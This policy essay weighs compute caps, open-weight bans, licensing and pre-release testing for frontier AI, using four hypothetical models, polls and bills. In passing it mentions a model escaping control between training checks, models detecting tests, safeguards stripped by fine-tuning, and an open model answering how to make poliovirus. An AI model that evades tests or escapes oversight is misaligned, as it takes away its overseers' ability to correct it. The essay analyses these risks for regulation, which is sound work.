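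Some mistakes cannot be corrected even when the developer hosts the model. The developer has to notice misuse first, and cannot take back instructions the model has already given. If one successful use could start an epidemic, switching the model off afterwards would be too late. A model that acted against its developer's wishes might also do lasting damage before anyone stopped it.

A testing law should therefore require stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights. It could require 299 attempts without a success, rather than the 59 that would be enough for a hosted model, along with a larger safety margin and tests on versions that experts have fine-tuned to be dangerous. At $85 an attempt, the extra 240 attempts would cost about $20,000 per task, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

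## Choosing between testing and the other three rules

A testing law does nothing about the models it doesn't cover, even if it demands strong evidence. The other three rules have the same limit. Four hypothetical models show how much the rules differ in what they cover.

Model A is a frontier model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and runs only on its American developer's servers. Model B is the earlier example, which has 100 billion parameters and took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its American developer distilled some of Model A's ability into it and published the weights. Model C is identical to B, except that a foreign company made and published it. Model D took as much compute to train as A, but its American developer hasn't released it and runs many copies of it as agents that write code and carry out experiments.

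### Four models under four rules

The table assumes a national cap of 10^24 FLOP, and licence and testing requirements that both start at 10^26 FLOP. The open-weight rule forbids publishing any model that testers find dangerous.

| Rule | A: hosted | B: domestic open weights | C: the same model from abroad | D: internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered without a treaty | Forbidden |
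| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | Not covered | Covered if testers find it dangerous | Not covered | Not covered |
| Licence from 10^26 FLOP | Needs a licence | Not covered | Not covered | Needs a licence if the law covers training |
| Test before release from 10^26 FLOP | Needs a test | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered until release |

The testing requirement covers only Model A, which is a problem for people who prefer testing. B's training compute is 9% of the trigger, but distillation has made B more capable than that figure suggests. A lower trigger of 10^25 FLOP would still not cover it. If the law added the compute of the model B was distilled from, as the EU's guidelines do, B's total would be 9 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^26 = 5.09 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the trigger. But the same clause would cover every weak model distilled from A. A short test of ability would identify B more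 directly.

The cap's row depends on timing. If A, B and D already existed when the agreement proposed by MIRI took effect, people could go on using them and could train each one further with up to 10^23 FLOP. For a model of B's size, that allows:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^11 tokens

B's developer could therefore start from an existing model and legally train it on about 170 billion tokens of A's answers. The cap stops B only if the developer has not yet done the original training.

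None of the national rules covers C, although it has the same weights as B. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese open models would apply to an American company that runs one on local servers, a start-up that improves one, or a European host of a modified copy. A start-up that improved C and published the result would have a model very similar to B, so the law has to define when a foreign model becomes a domestic one. Because C's weights are public, the government can at least test it without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

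A release rule would not cover D at all. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers it practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. He is much less sure about banning recursive self-improvement, and asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. D might routinely do both. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria for an evaluation and who would decide whether a model had met them.

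Most of the gaps in testing come from its trigger and its timing, and a drafter can change both. If a test of ability replaced the 10^26 trigger and the law covered internal use, testing would apply to A, B and D, the same three models that the cap forbids, but it would let the harmless ones go ahead.

### The case for testing

In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues for testing all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and exempting less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, so lawmakers don't have to decide beforehand.

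The main advantage of testing is that it measures the dangerous ability directly. Model B used less than 2% of model A's training compute, yet it might be nearly as good at breaking into networks, and only a test would reveal this. A test also lets officials leave a large model alone if it proves harmless, whereas a cap stops it before anyone can find out. Testers can add new tasks when attackers develop new methods, while the people who set a cap have to guess how much each advance is worth in FLOP.

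Testing also avoids a separate set of rules for open models. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the open source AI debate* likewise argues that policy should follow evidence about the risks of increasingly capable models, without treating open models as the problem. The standard of evidence can still be higher for models whose weights are published.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in a testing rule. It sells closed models and can afford a testing department, while a cheap open competitor would have to show that its model stays safe after other people have altered it. Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, would also protect it from government intervention. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators,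 who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Under that bill, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could not have shut down Fable 5 with a letter. Judicial review is a reasonable protection against arbitrary orders, and it would also greatly benefit the company that received the last order. The draft builds on a framework that covers only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A small company that published Model B would have no duties under it, though Amodei's statement calls for testing every sufficiently capable model.

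Testing also has supporters with less to gain from it. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants mandatory reviews of open and closed models and a ban on those that fail. In Britain, oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul should become law. The essay also argues that it is easier for a regulator to ask a few developers once to make their models resist jailbreaks than to ask thousands of businesses that use the models and lack the expertise and access to do it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to CityNews, though these would also increase demand for work like its own.

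### Danger before the test, and danger the test misses

MIRI's main objection to testing, and the reason for its proposed compute cap, is that a model may already be impossible to contain when its training ends. Checks during training address this only if abilities grow gradually. Otherwise, a model could gain a decisive ability between two checks and use it to escape.

A cap also relies on guesses. MIRI admits it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence, and that illicit research would not reduce the compute needed to 10^22 FLOP.

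MIRI's plan also assumes that existing models are safe to keep using, yet MIRI describes current evaluations as weak. They predict real-world performance poorly, often fail to bring out a model's best work, and neglect how the model interacts with the world around it. Supporters of a cap therefore also depend on judgements about finished models, but less often, and about models that people have already used for months. A testing agency must judge every new model with much less experience of it.

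The second objection is that tests miss abilities, because a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Advocates can reply that training compute is a worse measure, and that a developer can correct a mistake about a hosted model such as A. This reply is much weaker for B. According to MacCarthy, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy disagrees with people who conclude that testing the safeguards of open models is pointless, because users can also get round the safety features of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that is no reason to leave those features out.

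That is a good reason to require safeguards, though not to rely on them. If B is dangerous once experts have removed its refusals, its developer should not publish it, even if the original version refuses harmful requests.

### Tests without a power to block

A developer can ignore an alarming test result unless someone can force it to act. As oliritchie points out, UK AISI cannot compel companies to take part in testing, and if it finds a serious danger, it can only advise the developer and warn the government. oliritchie also suggests that companies may grant less voluntary access as models become more dangerous, because a company that has been warned could later face a negligence claim.

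Companies might become less open with UK AISI if a regulator could use what they said against them. The essay proposes keeping the two bodies separate and limiting what they share, as Britain already does in financial services. This would protect frank discussion, but the limits need an exception for imminent danger, because the regulator could not use its power to block if it never learned of the danger.

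In September 2026, American senators were negotiating a different approach, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care can outlast any particular test, since the developer has to use whatever methods are reasonable at the time. But a company may learn what "reasonable" means only in a dispute with the secretary, so the law would still need published standards.

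Adding a power to block answers the objection, but it makes the law work much like a licence. Advocates of testing will therefore find it hard to claim that the same law is both lighter than licensing and able to restrain companies.

### Models from other countries

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to pass American tests. He argues that exempting open models gives up leverage, and he notes that American and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres.

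Access to a market matters to a company that wants customers there, but much less to someone who downloads Model C and does not intend to obey the law. The British essay concedes that banning a model in Britain would not stop a virus created with its help from crossing the border. Its author still sees value in national rules for other harms, such as a chatbot starting sexual conversations with children. Those harms happen where people use the product, so a regulator can prevent them by keeping it off the market.

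All four rules have this problem when one country acts alone, as the column for C in the table shows. Any government can test a foreign open-weight model once its developer publishes it, but testing a rival country's unreleased model would require access to one of that country's most valuable secrets. Inspectors enforcing a cap could concentrate on chips and how long they have run. Those inspections would also be intrusive, and parts of the technology are unfinished, but they would reveal less about the model. If governments can agree to a cap, it would therefore probably be easier to verify than a testing agreement for foreign models like D.

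### Public and expert opinion

Advocates also say that testing has wider support than the other three rules. Polls show large majorities for testing, but few pollsters have asked people to choose between the four, and the closest questions often describe slightly different rules.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the fullest published wording. The institute, an American group that advocates AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The survey had no questions about compute caps, open weights or licences as such. The institute's undated poll, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, came closer to licensing by including certification before release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* gives figures for a licensing regime from a British survey by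 YouGov. The best figure for a power to block comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while the export order against Anthropic was in force.

| Nearest rule | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Making it illegal "for the time being" to build "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" | 63% chose this over no regulation (17%); 21% chose it over required guardrails (66%) |
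| Open-weight restriction | Export controls to "limit the sharing of AI software and hardware" with adversaries such as China and Russia | 64% for, 16% against |
| Licence, United States | Release only after a government board "certifies that companies properly account for extreme risks" | 80% chose this from four approaches |
| Licence, Britain | "A licensing regime" | 71% for |
| Testing | Companies "required to submit them for government safety review before releasing them to the public" | 65%, against 22% for voluntary review |
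| Testing | A bill requiring developers to "conduct safety tests before releasing these systems to the public" | 71% for, 13% against |
| Power to block | Federal authority to stop the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% for |

Support for the temporary ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for a ban. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that voters prefer testing to a cap. The guardrails option required measures to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. It did not mention tests. It also did not mention that the measures might fail, and people who were told this could well have answered differently.

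Support for a pause also varies widely with the choices pollsters offer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause, just under two-thirds of American adults supported pausing immediately until developers prove their systems safe. When Quinnipiac University offered four options in late September 2026, 30% of respondents wanted to pause the development of powerful systems to assess their safety, 47% to slow it down, 14% to keep the present pace and 5% to speed it up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

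In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, after being told that this might slow development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to 최, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. Many people evidently want both standards and a slower pace. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September also found support for a slowdown, with 55% calling it a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

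People care who writes the rules. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. In a dispute over safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the companies, and the rest were unsure. A testing law might therefore lose support if voters saw it as Anthropic's bill, even if they liked the idea of testing.

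Support may also be shallower than these percentages suggest. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. By November the issue seems to have mattered more to voters. In one exit poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the polls asked different questions, and people care about data centres for reasons such as electricity bills, so the difference between 6% and 56% doesn't measure how far opinion moved.

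International rules also have some public support. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 University of Maryland survey of registered voters, found that respondents favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. In the June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. Respondents had first read that such agreements might hold America back while China continued.

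Expert surveys, such as the 2023 one that Scher and colleagues cite, often measure how dangerous researchers think AI is, not which rule they think would work. One researcher who thinks the danger is great might support a cap because she thinks testing is too unreliable, while another might support testing because he thinks Congress would never pass a cap. Individual experts do take sides, but their warnings don't always address regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, according to CityNews, but that comparison is about the size of the risk, not how to regulate it.

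### Disagreements about facts and about risk

A simple calculation helps to separate what evidence could settle from what it couldn't. Suppose companies want to train 100 models above a cap, and a few would be dangerous. The cap stops all 100. Testing wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones and misses some of the dangerous ones. The cap is then the better rule only if the expected harm from one missed model is more than a certain multiple of the benefit from one harmless model:

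break-even multiple = harmless models that testing allows ÷ dangerous models that testing misses

| Dangerous models in 100 | Share that testing misses | Harmless models allowed | Dangerous models missed | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 93 | 0.2 | About 470 |
| 2 | 50% | 93 | 1 | 93 |
| 10 | 10% | 86 | 1 | 86 |
| 10 | 50% | 86 | 5 | 17 |

In the earlier example, the benefit is $20 billion and a catastrophe does $20 trillion of harm. If every missed model caused a catastrophe, the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, and the cap would be better in every row. If one missed model in 100 did, the expected harm would be ten times the benefit, and testing would be better in every row. If one in ten did, the expected harm would be 100 times the benefit, and testing would be better only in the first row, where dangerous models are rare and the tests are good.

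Several of these inputs are questions of fact. The share of dangerous models that testing misses has to include those that do harm before anyone can test them, so it depends on how suddenly abilities appear as well as on the testers' skill. Governments could learn more about this share by recording which tests each model passed and what people later found it could do. Faster algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap stop fewer dangerous models, because developers can build them with less compute. If other countries don't cooperate and a foreign company would soon build the same dangerous model, a domestic cap prevents less harm but still gives up the benefits of the harmless models it blocks.

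People who agreed on all these numbers could still choose differently. The calculation treats a catastrophe as a very large loss that enough benefits could outweigh, but many people would refuse to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for any number of useful products. oliritchie considers even a 1% chance of ending civilisation unconscionably high. Lorica, who says he thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, would by default apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. They disagree partly about the odds, which evidence could change, and partly about how much proof of danger a government should need before it interferes.

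People who support the same rule may also want different things from it. MIRI sets its cap to prevent superintelligence, and puts it below today's frontier only as a precaution. It notes that someone worried about job losses might want a cap low enough to stop new models from surpassing existing ones. Evidence that somewhat stronger models would not cause a catastrophe would give MIRI a reason to raise its cap, but it would not reassure the person worried about jobs.

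### Combining the rules

A legislature can combine these rules, most commonly by using compute to decide which models officials look at and tests to decide what happens to them. Developers would report every training run above a fairly low threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, and each finished model would go through a short screening test. Models with worrying scores would get a full review before internal use or release. Officials could then approve a model for hosted use only, allow its publication, or hold it back until the developer fixed a fault.

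The screening test keeps the work manageable. If developers trained 300 such models a year, a 30-day review of each would take 9,000 days of work, or about 25 teams working all year. Screening each model for one day would take 300 days. If one in ten then needed a full review, the total would rise to 1,200 days, which four teams could handle.

The weakness is that a dangerous model gets through if either stage misses it. If the screen missed 20% of the dangerous models and the full review missed 10% of those sent on to it, 28% would get through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). The screen should therefore have a low bar for sending models on, even though more harmless ones would then get a full review. The scheme would cover A, B and D. For C, officials could run the same tests on the published weights and warn the people who defend likely targets.

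Current proposals combine the rules in other ways, most of which Crowell & Moring describes. The proposals differ especially in how they would treat the unreleased Model D.

| Proposal | What it combines | Likely effect on Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban, a pause, permission to develop and approval before deployment | The company could not train it during the pause |
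| Framework from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed | A ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, a safety agency and breach reports | Forbidden if it designs more capable AI systems |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Representative Ro Khanna | A ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties | Forbidden for now if it has that ability |
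| SAFE AI Act, from Senator Mark Warner | Government-led testing and a ban on software meant to bypass safety controls | Government evaluators would test it before internal use, according to Hashim and colleagues |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Company tests, outside evaluators and court orders | A judge might halt its use, if the risk is high enough |

Warner's ban on bypass software deals with people who modify a model after release. It could make ready-made tools for stripping Model B's refusals harder to find, but it would do little against a skilled attacker, who can fine-tune the model with software that has many legitimate uses.

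The bans in the El-Sayed and Khanna proposals still need tests, because somebody has to determine whether D can improve the process that produces its successors. A ban on an ability therefore has every weakness of the tests used to detect it. Because the ability would make its model illegal, a company also has little reason to look for it and a motive to hide the result.

A cap and a testing law can also support each other. Congress could set the cap above the largest training run so far, require tests of every capable model below it, and let the regulator raise the cap in steps when tests give good evidence that the previous generation was under control. Developers could keep improving methods and data in the meantime, so the cap would slow progress without stopping it. It would mainly serve to stop developers from making another jump in scale before testers had learned from the last one.

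The law could also link the cap to the quality of the tests. If evaluators reported that they could no longer reach a conclusion about the most capable models, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, the regulator would have to keep the cap where it was until they could. Companies would then have a strong reason to pay for better tests and give evaluators enough time. They would also have a reason to press for a favourable conclusion, so the regulator rather than the developer should choose and pay the evaluators.
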